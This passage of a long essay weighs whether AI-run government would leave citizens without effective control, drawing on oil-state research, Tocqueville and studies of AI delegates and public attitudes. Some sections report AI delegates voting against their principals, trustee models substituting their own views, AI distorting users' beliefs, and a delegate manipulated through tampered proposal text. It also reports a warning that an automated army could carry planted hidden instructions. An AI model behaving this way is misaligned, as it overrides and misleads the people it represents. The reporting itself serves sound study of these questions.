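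Ross also looked for the mechanism. States that relied more on taxing goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the oil effect by 17 per cent, so the lack of taxation seems to explain some of the effect, though perhaps not much. Oil money also pays for patronage and police. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who saw little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money.

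Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in 2011. Because oil states might be undemocratic for reasons older than their oil, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. They did not find that oil made countries less democratic. Ross had already reported in a footnote that his own oil effect was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that removes lasting differences between countries.

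Andersen and Ross replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profits. During the 1970s, governments in developing countries gained control of the money, and from about 1980 the same data show a pronounced curse. Ranjit Lall agreed with them in 2017, after using statistical estimates to fill in the missing data. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. And according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

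Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied the reverse case in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, which followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in many places during those decades, so a better measure is the gain relative to the general trend among these producers, which was about 9 percentage points after 15 years, and about 13 for countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common, and repression didn't rise in response.

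This is fairly good evidence that a government's income affects how accountable it is to its people, but it doesn't separate two explanations. A government losing its oil money needs its taxpayers more, but it also has less money to buy them off. AI revenue would presumably affect both, so citizens may have less reason than scholars to care which explanation is right.

### Comfort without a voice

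These studies measure democracy, but absolute disempowerment is also about whether people can live decently, and oil states differ enormously on that. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 paper proposing a tax on AI use, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of Oman.

*The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned about the same from natural resources, just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and the president's small circle kept the money.

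Oman is much closer to Tocqueville's shepherd and flock, except that its people did not elect their ruler. It shows that a state can look after people well for forty years without depending on their taxes. But Eibl and Hertog find that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, and Oman's rulers had fought a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone in a state with advanced AI, since surveillance could find the rebels early and cheap armed drones could defeat them. A ruler who had made concessions out of fear could also withdraw them once the threat was gone.

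Norway is the hard case for the analogy because it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world despite its oil. It takes about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, against 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and has saved more than 300,000 dollars per inhabitant in a public fund. Drago and Laine attribute its democracy to institutions that existed before the oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected online that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. The objection is fair, although Ross's results fit Drago and Laine's explanation. In his model, a new oil field worth 10 billion dollars a year lowers the democracy score of a country of twenty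 million people by 0.93 points if its income is 800 dollars a head, but by only 0.16 points if its income is 8,000.

### From oil money to AI money

The countries likely to automate their governments first include many rich democracies, which are more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea. A strict reading of the oil research therefore implies that AI revenue would do them little political harm, which is a difficulty for Drago and Laine's argument.

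The best answer from those who hold this view is that Norway never stopped needing Norwegians. Most of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, chiefly an economy in which people work, and Norwegians staff its ministries, its army and its oil platforms. Oil replaces some of a government's tax revenue but very little else that citizens provide, and even Saudi Arabia needs soldiers. AI might replace the clerks and the soldiers too. No country has ever been in that position, so we can't learn much about it from Norway's success or Equatorial Guinea's misery. Rulers of oil states also have a reason to educate people for other work, because oil runs out or loses its market, whereas they would face no such deadline with AI.

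The money might not reach the government, however. An oil field stays where it is, but a company can book the profits from an AI system in whatever country it likes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a state whose AI comes from a foreign multinational. A tax on robots is easy to collect there but misses most of the lasting profit, which goes to the owner of the software. A levy on digital services reaches some of it. Most countries could therefore be in the position of oil producers before the 1970s, when foreign companies took the rent. If Andersen and Ross are right, the resource curse was weak or absent in those years because governments still had to find money elsewhere. But those governments could tax people who had work. A state with neither wages nor AI profits to tax would depend heavily on the foreign company, and its citizens might have less influence over that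 company than over any ministry.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI early, before they lose their incentive to care about citizens. But a successful tax would supply the kind of income that the rentier argument warns about. The risk would depend largely on who received the money. If the law paid it directly to citizens and the government had to tax them to get some of it back, ministers would at least have to ask for it, though they could also change the law.

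### Tocqueville's worst despotism

Tocqueville thought the worst form of democratic despotism would put centralised power in the hands of "an irresponsible person or body of persons", meaning people answerable to nobody. He ranked despotisms by how much they degrade people, not by how harshly they treat them, so a light and generous administration could still be the worst kind if nobody could call it to account.

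At first, voters would still choose the ministers, and ministers would choose the AI systems. Tocqueville accepted a second safeguard, a ruler "narrowly watched" by a legislature that is really elected and independent. This would be hard for a parliament whose members need AI to understand what the administration's AI has done. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight boards to continue to exist formally but struggle in practice. A legislature would meet Tocqueville's standard if it had its own experts, its own systems and the power to switch off the ministry's systems, but not if it only received a summary from the ministry's own system.

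If oversight failed, the arrangement would become the form of despotism Tocqueville ranked worst, in one of two ways. A few officials or executives might control the systems and answer to nobody, which is what he had in mind. Or the systems might keep running with nobody effectively in control. He didn't imagine this second case, since he wrote about people holding power, but his reason for the ranking applies to it. A citizen whom the state doesn't listen to or need would find it hard to believe that he obeys himself, or that the state repays him for the rights he has lost.

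### What could outlast the need

Democracies already support many people who will never repay them. They pay for the care of severely disabled people and spend enormous sums on pensioners. This is partly self-interest, since pensioners vote and workers expect to be old one day, but it shows that votes can protect people who have stopped working. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter earns a wage, and if nobody earned one, the whole electorate would be unemployed.

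An election can remove a leader who refuses to go only if soldiers and officials stop obeying him. If AI systems have replaced them, the outcome depends on whose instructions those systems accept after the count. Engineers and legislators could settle this beforehand by building systems that obey only the lawful winner and letting a court decide who that is, but they would have to do it while people still had the leverage to insist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders could plant hidden instructions in an automated army, so a good law would not be enough.

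Tocqueville especially trusted courts and the press. A court has to hear anyone who brings a complaint, however humble and whether or not they are useful to the economy. It also deals with small private matters, which is where he expected the damage. Automation might help, because an AI system could apply a ruling to every similar case overnight, while ministries can take years. But judges command no troops, so they can restrain a government only if it fears how someone would react to its ignoring them.

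Rulers' own values may matter more than the economic argument allows. People who grew up in a democracy don't become indifferent to their neighbours as soon as those neighbours stop paying tax. If AI makes a country ten times richer, keeping everyone comfortable might take a few per cent of its income, so rulers would need only mild goodwill to do it. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would ease the pressure, but reply in *The Intelligence Curse* that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural stopping point, and that people should worry about the long-run stability of any arrangement in which they have no power. Goodwill is also hard to pass on, because even if the first generation of rulers had it, their successors would have grown up in a country where ordinary people had never been necessary.

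*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states govern by threatening punishment and by inspiring loyalty, sacrifice and honour. Autonomous AI agents respond to neither, and they can cross borders and break laws. The regime would also have a growing number of redundant and resentful citizens. If this is right, a ruler who replaced his generals with machines would trade one danger for another. That might shorten his rule, but it wouldn't give citizens any say in who ruled next.

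### How long people would feel in control

In Tocqueville's account, citizens' feeling of control is useful to the government, because people who believe they chose their guardian obey him without much supervision. A state that could enforce its rules with little effort, and had no use for people's work, would gain little from that belief. It might let elections lapse, or stop pretending that they mattered. The feeling of control would then mark a middle stage, in which the state no longer responded to its citizens but still benefited from their willing obedience.

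People's belief that they govern themselves could also last. Elections cost very little, and plenty of autocrats hold them. The permanent disempowerment that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes could leave people numerous and prosperous, and they might go on voting for centuries and feeling that it mattered. The evidence doesn't show whether the belief is more likely to last or to fade. Oman's example suggests that people can stay comfortable without either taxes or elections, so they might lose the belief well before they lost anything material.

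Surveys taken in the middle stage could not distinguish these futures, since contented voters would give the same answers in both. Public accounts might show the difference earlier. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which taxes on AI and the companies that depend on it make national budgets look like those of oil states. The number of people whose refusal could still stop a policy would be equally informative, but no statistical office publishes it.

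## The view that AI could return control to citizens

Citizens have less drastic ways to stop a policy than refusing to cooperate. They can take an agency to court, expose a minister's mistake or persuade a legislature to change the law. These take knowledge and time that most people don't have, but AI reduces how much of each they need. Some writers therefore expect AI to give people more control over public rules than they ever had under human officials.

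### Administrators that do as the law tells them

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the problem that a legislature relies on thousands of officials to carry out its laws, and they don't all do what it intended. Some neglect their work, some favour the industry they regulate, and others disagree in good faith. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) cites a study of one Social Security office in which some judges granted fewer than 10 per cent of disability claims and others more than 90 per cent, a disparity that no voter had asked for.

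The machine learning systems Coglianese has in mind need a mathematical objective. A legislature can tell officials to be reasonable, but someone has to define success for the system, such as how many undeserved payments are acceptable to avoid one wrongful refusal. Coglianese expects this to push legislatures towards clearer laws. Before relying on a system, an agency could give the same randomly selected cases to the system and to human officials, then have experts examine the cases where they disagreed. He sees little room for corruption once the system is running, provided that its designers answer to the public and its objective fits the law.

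This is a good answer to Crawford's worry about authorless control, because a written objective has an author. In the town that closes its shops at six, the council could change one number and the new closing time would apply everywhere the next morning, with no inspectors to retrain or persuade. Residents who could influence the council would have more effective control than before.

However, legislators often write vague laws because they can't agree on precise ones, and the people who build the system may then settle the dispute for them, as they would with microdirectives. The pressure to be precise has also weakened since 2021, because a ministry can now tell a language model to "apply the law fairly", an instruction as vague as any statute. A precise public objective would therefore probably require a law demanding one.

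Coglianese asks agencies for fairly modest explanations of their algorithms. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer works, but doesn't have to explain how, and Coglianese thinks agencies could justify algorithms in much the same way. That is reasonable for temperature, which everyone defines alike, but people disagree about what makes someone too ill to work, and testing an algorithm against past decisions can't settle that disagreement.

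He also worries that an automated state would lack empathy. He would rather courts recognised a right to human empathy than a right to a human decision, since human decisions can be worse than automated ones. An official with time to listen would give people some of the recognition Sorota says they need. But if she can't reopen the case, she makes the applicant feel more in control without giving him any control over the decision.

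### Cheap expertise

In Coglianese's argument, AI makes the administration more obedient to the legislature, which helps citizens only if the legislature listens to them. Page (2026), an economist, argues in *AI and democracy* that AI could also help make the legislature listen, because cheap expertise will strengthen laypeople against experts and citizens against politicians. Voters could have an AI agent check a minister's claim against the evidence and against what she said five years ago. Ministers who expected this would make fewer dubious claims.

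He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true statements from false ones. They improved about as much as people do with an ordinary internet search. That is reassuring about accuracy, but people have had search engines for decades without much shift in power. To change that, AI would have to get people to check claims more often, or to check claims that a search can't easily settle.

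Page is optimistic only if agents serve the individual and there is enough competition and transparency to stop AI companies from slanting what the agents say. He also warns that AI would make surveillance cheap. In its last years, the East German secret police needed about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. Whether cheap expertise helps citizens more than the state therefore depends on institutions that limit what the state may do with it.

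### Tocqueville's remedies and their AI counterparts

Tocqueville wanted a strong government that could not abuse its strength. In aristocracies, nobles whom the king could not dismiss limited his power. Since nobody could bring back the nobility, Tocqueville proposed substitutes that ordinary people could build.

One of Tocqueville's remedies was to hand part of the administration to local bodies of private citizens and to elect some public officers. Elected officers don't owe their posts to the central government, so it can't make them do whatever it wants. A recent experiment in Seoul partly resembles this. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a summary of a July 2026 workshop, a team led by the political scientist Euiyoung Kim chose fifty residents of one district at random to deliberate on climate policy. Other residents could submit opinions online. AI helped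 them express their views, sorted the submissions to show which views were widely shared, and summarised the submissions for the fifty. This lets an assembly hear from far more people than could fit in a room. But Tocqueville's local bodies would have administered public affairs themselves, and an assembly that only advises doesn't change who makes the decisions.

He also hoped that associations would take the place of powerful nobles. A government can quietly oppress one person, but a large association will protest, and in defending its own rights it protects everyone's. The most successful AI counterpart is Team Mirai, a Japanese party that the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025. A voter describes a problem to an AI interviewer, which asks questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the draft only if the voter confirms it. If the draft gets enough support, it becomes an official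 proposal that the party's lawmakers may submit to the legislature.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, report that Team Mirai collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions before the February 2026 election, in which it won 11 seats in the lower house. The major parties promised to cut the sales tax, but Team Mirai, after reviewing dozens of suggestions, proposed keeping it and giving families a child tax credit.

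So conversations with an AI system can reach a national legislature. It is harder to tell how much difference they made, because a party with 6,000 suggestions can find support for most things it already wanted to do. Many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as extending a vaccination programme to men, and it doesn't act on divisive questions without a consensus. Tocqueville might have been more interested in its volunteer app, because volunteers work together for something, while each voter talks to the AI interviewer alone. The app recorded about 100,000 campaign actions per day before the election.

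Tocqueville valued the press because it lets the weakest and loneliest person appeal to the whole nation. He thought servitude could never be complete where the press was free. AI can find things worth publishing that no journalist has time to look for. Page describes Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to examine parliamentarians' expenses and publish suspicious claims. Team Mirai has built a similar tool for political finances, and another that summarises bills, describes their effects and answers questions about them. Sanders and Schneier report that Japan's ruling party has agreed to start using both.

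### Courts and forms

Tocqueville wanted the courts, which have to hear even the humblest complaint, to grow stronger as government reached further into private life. But bringing a complaint takes skill. A person without a lawyer may never manage to file one, though chatbots can now draft the court papers.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33 per cent of the cases, and the trend was nearly flat. Afterwards they brought 16.94 per cent, and by the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year 22.3 per cent. The rise remained after controlling for district, type of case and the pandemic, though the timing doesn't prove that AI caused it.

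Cohen-Sasson then looked for complaints whose wording suggested the use of AI. These cited more law than other complaints by people without lawyers, and more of their plaintiffs were first-time filers (79 per cent, compared with 70 per cent). Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of those with suspected AI wording and 53.6 per cent of the rest. Plaintiffs in the suspected AI cases won no more often than the others. He distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy, and so far AI seems to have widened mainly access to drafting.

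The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because if AI encourages people with weak cases to sue, the success rate will fall even if it helps everyone who uses it. And if the success rate stays constant while the number of cases rises by half, more people still win. But there are signs that the help is poor. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers lack procedural knowledge that general AI systems don't reliably supply, and notes that courts are receiving complaints that cite invented cases. Among cases that usually challenge a federal agency, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose in tax cases but fell in Social Security and immigration cases.

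Tocqueville's last remedy was respect for forms, the procedures that slow the use of power. He thought democratic peoples were impatient with forms but needed them more than anyone. A notice period or a hearing delays the government and gives the citizen "time to look about him". AI can make that time more useful. A resident with two weeks to respond to a 300-page plan may not have time to read it all, but with AI she can find the page about her street in a minute.

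AI can also remove the delay that collecting signatures imposes on votes started by citizens. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where AI drafts a measure for mass deportations, finds sympathetic voters and directs the volunteers, so that a campaign that once took years takes days. Invented supporters then drown out the opposition. He calls this future "Automated Plebiscites" and proposes watermarks on AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits. These would help people know who is speaking, but a minimum wait before the vote would do more to restore the delay.

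### AI delegates

Even with better tools, few people want to spend their free time on issues like zoning. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a proposal by the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall to give each citizen "a tireless, automated delegate". The delegate could follow politics for the citizen, suggest how to vote, or even make policy alongside human supervisors.

Elections make people choose between bundles of policies, a problem that AI delegates could solve. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between random pairs of proposals drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. He and his colleagues trained language models on some of each person's choices and had them predict that person's other choices. The models were generally more accurate than a rule that left-wing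 voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. That rule is easy to beat, but a vote for a candidate conveys little more about a person's preferences than the rule does.

Hall's students had less success. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a class of thirty who each trained a delegate in conversation and tested it on ten shareholder proposals. On average, the delegates matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would have matched about 50 per cent. Two delegates matched all ten votes. One of their students had asked for the questions she would find hardest, and the other had told the AI to argue with him. In a mock legislature, one delegate then voted against its student's wishes every time, and several paid for votes they already had. The delegates ran on a small model, and stronger ones would probably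 make fewer mistakes. But a stronger model wouldn't help with the many issues on which students didn't know what they thought. Some felt they were "letting Claude do the thinking for us".

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents act as delegates for their users. An agent interviews its user and then joins debates for her, often without her knowing which ones. She can read and correct anything it says, but of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, and in one debate 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues warn that such agents could distort collective decisions while seeming to widen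 participation, and that the people they misrepresent might never find out.

### A second guardian

Someone who can understand the law only through an AI system has acquired a second guardian, even if the system is benign and she chose it herself, as Tocqueville's citizens chose theirs.

How much this matters depends on whether the system tries to follow a citizen's wishes or serve her interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had language models vote on behalf of a hundred invented Americans. The models acted either as delegates, predicting how each person would vote, or as trustees, estimating what would be good for that person over the short and long term. On contested issues, giving more weight to the long term moved the trustees' votes towards the model's own opinions. Agreement with the model's default position rose from 57 to 72 per cent for one model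 and from 63 to 83 per cent for another. Averaged across models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 per cent.

On questions where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the same shift brought votes closer to the experts' view. So a trustee can protect people from mistakes, but it can't be relied on to distinguish questions that have expert answers from those that depend on what people value. It would also describe its conclusions as the voter's own interests, which would make them harder to argue with than an open order from a ministry.

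Political campaigns could also target the few AI assistants that many voters use. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall points out that if a campaign could learn which wording sways the three systems voters consult, it would no longer have to persuade millions of people. He reversed his own delegate's advice by tampering with the text of a proposal. He recommends treating AI as one adviser among several.

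Defenders can fairly reply that most people have never read a statute and have always depended on lawyers, newspapers or parties to explain the law. A second opinion from a lawyer is expensive, while one from an AI system is nearly free. But this reply works only if the AI systems make different mistakes. In HABERMOLT, agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the site's own agents.

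### When the other side has better AI

Governments and large firms may have better AI systems than citizens do. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people with weaker systems could fail to notice the disadvantage. AI agents negotiated over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, and in some rounds the company randomly gave people either its best model or a weaker one. The weaker agents got worse deals. One sold a broken folding bike for 38 dollars, while a stronger agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for 65. Yet participants rated the deals' fairness at 4.05 with the stronger model and 4.06 with the weaker one, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

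The employees were volunteers trading things they didn't much want, so they may not have looked closely at their deals. People would examine a tax bill more carefully than the price of some ping-pong balls. But a taxpayer whose agent negotiates with a better one at the tax office sees only her own settlement, while the employees could also see the results of other rounds.

People with weaker AI agents also lose most by haggling. A cleverer opponent has less to gain if the tax office must apply a published rule and an independent judge decides disputes. Tocqueville's courts and forms would therefore do more to protect people with ordinary AI than an attempt to give everybody the best model. Powerful groups would also oppose that attempt. In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Anton Leicht supports proposals to spread AI's power among individuals, but says that developers earn more from systems that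 work without people and that governments are reluctant to give up control. He adds that the public may not demand tools that give individuals more power, because a gradual loss of power can be soothing when it comes with money.

### Counting preferences or forming citizens

Even if every delegate were accurate, loyal and as good as the government's, Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* would still object, because it distinguishes two purposes of civic life: aggregation, which turns people's preferences into decisions, and formation, which turns people into citizens who can govern themselves by making them share responsibility for decisions. Tocqueville admired juries for their effect on jurors, even though he thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that a person in public office has to "weigh interests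 not his own", which someone whose agent votes for her never has to do.

Nearly all existing tools for AI and democracy aggregate individuals' views. *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that AI deliberation projects assume people are disinterested individuals exchanging reasons, and treat groups as temporary ways of combining their views. But members of unions, churches and neighbourhood campaigns have common interests and stay together after the vote.

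Most people today do little that would form them as citizens, so AI can't take much of it away. Cosmos Institute more or less admits this in saying that modern institutions gave up on formation long ago. But the few occasions that remain, such as juries and school boards, also teach people to tell good representation from bad. Someone who has never had to settle a dispute about a road will find it hard to judge whether her delegate settled one well. If people lost this practice, they would lose effective control as well as character.

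One reply is to build tools that leave people more capable. In a prize essay for Cosmos Institute, the AI researcher Chris Pang asks for AI tutors that strengthen students' judgment, and observes that researchers can measure the effects of dependence and indoctrination. The student who made his delegate argue with him is a small example. He had to defend his opinions, and he got a perfect delegate from only a handful of questions, though with thirty students and ten votes, that could be luck. Participants at the Seoul workshop took a similar view of citizens' assemblies. They thought AI could help more by improving how members deliberate than by adding voices.

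Cosmos Institute doubts that any AI system can teach people to be citizens, because they learn this by answering for consequences alongside others who share them. It accepts that AI can help someone understand a planning document or find neighbours who care about the same thing. Its position is therefore closer than it sounds to the view that AI could return control to citizens, since a tool that can't give people responsibility can still help them get to a meeting where they would have some.

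The other reply relies on associations. A. E. Snow, who expects the state to stop needing capable citizens, writes that "a chess club without players is not a more efficient chess club". A club, parish or choir consists of its members, so it has a lasting reason to keep them involved, whereas a ministry can replace its clerks and remain a ministry. Snow wants the state to protect many such associations without running any of them. They would keep people practised at acting together, but a chess club has no say over closing times, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might not protect their clubs. The workshop's participants also had doubts, and in a poll among themselves they agreed most widely that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail when they meet real political incentives.

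### Being heard and being able to change the rule

The café owner who lost her summer evenings could use AI to object in two ways. She could use one tool to send her complaint to the council and get a courteous, well-reasoned reply within a minute, with a chart showing that officials have recorded her view. She could use another to learn that sixty other cafés have the same complaint, that the council must hold a public hearing if fifty businesses ask for one, and that the owners could all meet at a particular time.

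She might well prefer the first, which is quicker and makes her feel heard. But it gives her effective control only if complaints sometimes change the closing time, and she can't tell that from the quality of the reply. The council could show whether they do by publishing how often it changes a decision after an objection, and how often it changes the rule itself after many objections succeed. If objections doubled but neither figure changed, however good the objections were, the tool would have given people a better way to complain without giving them more control over the rule.

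The second tool puts her in front of people who have the power to change the rule and a duty to answer her. She can also check what the tool tells her by asking the other owners whether they really lost money. She may lose at the hearing and feel less in control than if she had stayed home and read the polite reply. But she would know who decided against her and why, and she would have sixty allies for the next council election.

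## Do people feel less in control when AI decides?

The writers who think AI would hide the loss of control expect people to keep feeling in control while their effective control falls. Those who expect resentment think people would also feel less in control, perhaps before their effective control falls.

Researchers have some evidence, but it comes from two quite different settings. In one, people learn that an AI system makes decisions about them. In the other, they use an AI system for convenience, and nobody mentions control.

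### When people know that AI is deciding

The most direct test is a British experiment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 members of an online panel to read three descriptions of how government handles tax returns, welfare applications and risk assessments for bail, and to imagine that their own country's government worked that way. Each person read one of five versions of each description, chosen at random.

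In one version, trained officials do the work slowly and make some mistakes. In another, an AI system does it faster and more cheaply. The remaining three also describe AI as faster and cheaper, but each adds a fault: the state has lost so many experts that it could hardly go back to human officials, citizens struggle to get a human to review a decision, or nobody can find out how the system decides.

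After each description, people rated two statements from 1 to 7. One was that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and the other was that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect their lives.

| What people read | Average felt loss of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it faster and more cheaply | about 4.50 |
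| The same, but the state can no longer manage without AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody can see how the AI decides | 5.43 |

People felt somewhat less in control of the government even when they had read only good things about the AI system. The same favourable description raised their trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71. This combination of more trust and less sense of control is close to how Tocqueville's citizens regard their guardian. It fits poorly with both the view that people resent AI as such and the view that they feel no loss at all.

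Most of the drop in felt control came from the faults. Praise alone accounts for a little over a quarter of the difference between the first and third rows of the table. Under human officials, 45.4 per cent of answers were on the powerless side of the scale, compared with 81.6 per cent when the state could no longer manage without AI. But the people who read about the faults drew the right conclusion, because the text described a country that had lost effective control. Their answers show that felt control follows effective control when somebody tells people about the loss, which a ministry would rarely do.

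The experiment also has no version that describes human officials with the same faults, such as an office whose decisions nobody can understand or challenge. Such an office would presumably make people feel powerless too, so the large effects can't be put down to AI alone. The small effect of the favourable version is better evidence about AI, although that version compares a fast machine with slow clerks.

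The wording may also have contributed to the effect. In the tax version about challenging decisions, people read that "an anonymous machine" makes the important decisions, and were then asked whether anonymous forces control their lives. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were hypothetical and that the panel was not a random sample. The scenarios also describe AI that applies rules, and people might react differently to AI that writes them.

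Wuttke and colleagues expect what they call "failure by success". At first, people welcome faster services and governments extend the use of AI. Later, people notice the faults and lose confidence in both the government and the technology. The researchers approximated this later stage in an experiment by telling people about faults they might learn of in future. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of those who read about a fault wanted the state to use less AI. The forecast is plausible if the public eventually learns of the faults, but those who think AI would hide the loss of control doubt that the public will.

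### Using AI and being judged by it

Polls also find that people object to AI mainly when it makes decisions about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72 per cent of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, and 27 per cent used one every day. But fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision.

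Health care shows a similar division. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that people were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In Britain, Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests* reports that more people saw risks than benefits in the public sector's use of AI, and that many feared losing human contact and oversight.

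Many people already say they have little control over AI. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* found that in 2025, 57 per cent of Americans thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61 per cent wanted more control. Most of the 1,000 people surveyed for Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) doubted they had any influence over how AI is governed, and about 63 per cent thought AI mainly benefited wealthy investors and big corporations.

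These numbers are striking given that AI does not yet run much of the government, but they need a baseline. People might report just as little control over their electricity tariff or the tax code. In the British experiment, nearly half the answers were on the powerless side even when human officials did all the work. If people already feel this little control, AI can take away less of it than Tocqueville's picture of citizens consoled by elections would suggest.

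Asking people about AI also draws their attention to it, so someone who has never wondered how her council processes permits may form an opinion on the spot. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, reports how people thought they would feel if they found out that AI had been involved in things like a speech or a painting. The answers leaned negative in all seven scenarios, but many people expressed no view either way.

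A government could appear to meet people's wish for a human to make the final decision by having an official sign everything. In one of the British tax scenarios, an official signs every assessment but has become "a mere rubber stamp". People who knew this felt much less in control, though anyone who knew only about the signature might well have felt reassured.

### When people merely use it

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, examines people who choose to use AI. Its four authors include Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper. They had AI classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's system, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values.

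In one of their illustrations, a person cares about a forest that a development would clear, but she is short of time and asks an AI system to draft her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, she loses some influence over the decision, even though she understands the facts and knows what she wants. She might still feel she had done her duty as a citizen.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

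To see whether users minded, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Where there were signs that harm had actually happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or taken on a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, and many of these users expressed regret. Some who had sent personal messages that Claude wrote said afterwards, "it wasn't me".

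People can look back at a message they sent and see what came of it, but a false belief looks the same to them as a true one. If the same is true of public rules, people would be more likely to notice that an AI agent had misrepresented them at a hearing than that it had wrongly convinced them a rule was unavoidable.

That goes fairly far beyond the data, though. People chose whether to rate a conversation, and each rating covered the whole conversation. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply. A thumbs up measures approval, and someone can approve of good service without feeling in control. Claude's users were mostly dealing with their own work and lives, and they could stop whenever they liked.

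A randomized experiment found a similar pattern in people's approval of AI. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy found the system more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard the case against. Later corrections reversed the change in belief, so people could still recover from being misled, but they needed someone to tell them it had happened.

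Users notice some loss of control to AI but seem to excuse it. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 39 per cent of users of chatbots and similar systems said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated. Yet most people were still generally positive about their own use, and the share of American adults who used such systems weekly rose from 52 per cent in early 2025 to 65 per cent in May 2026.

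### Hidden influence over opinions

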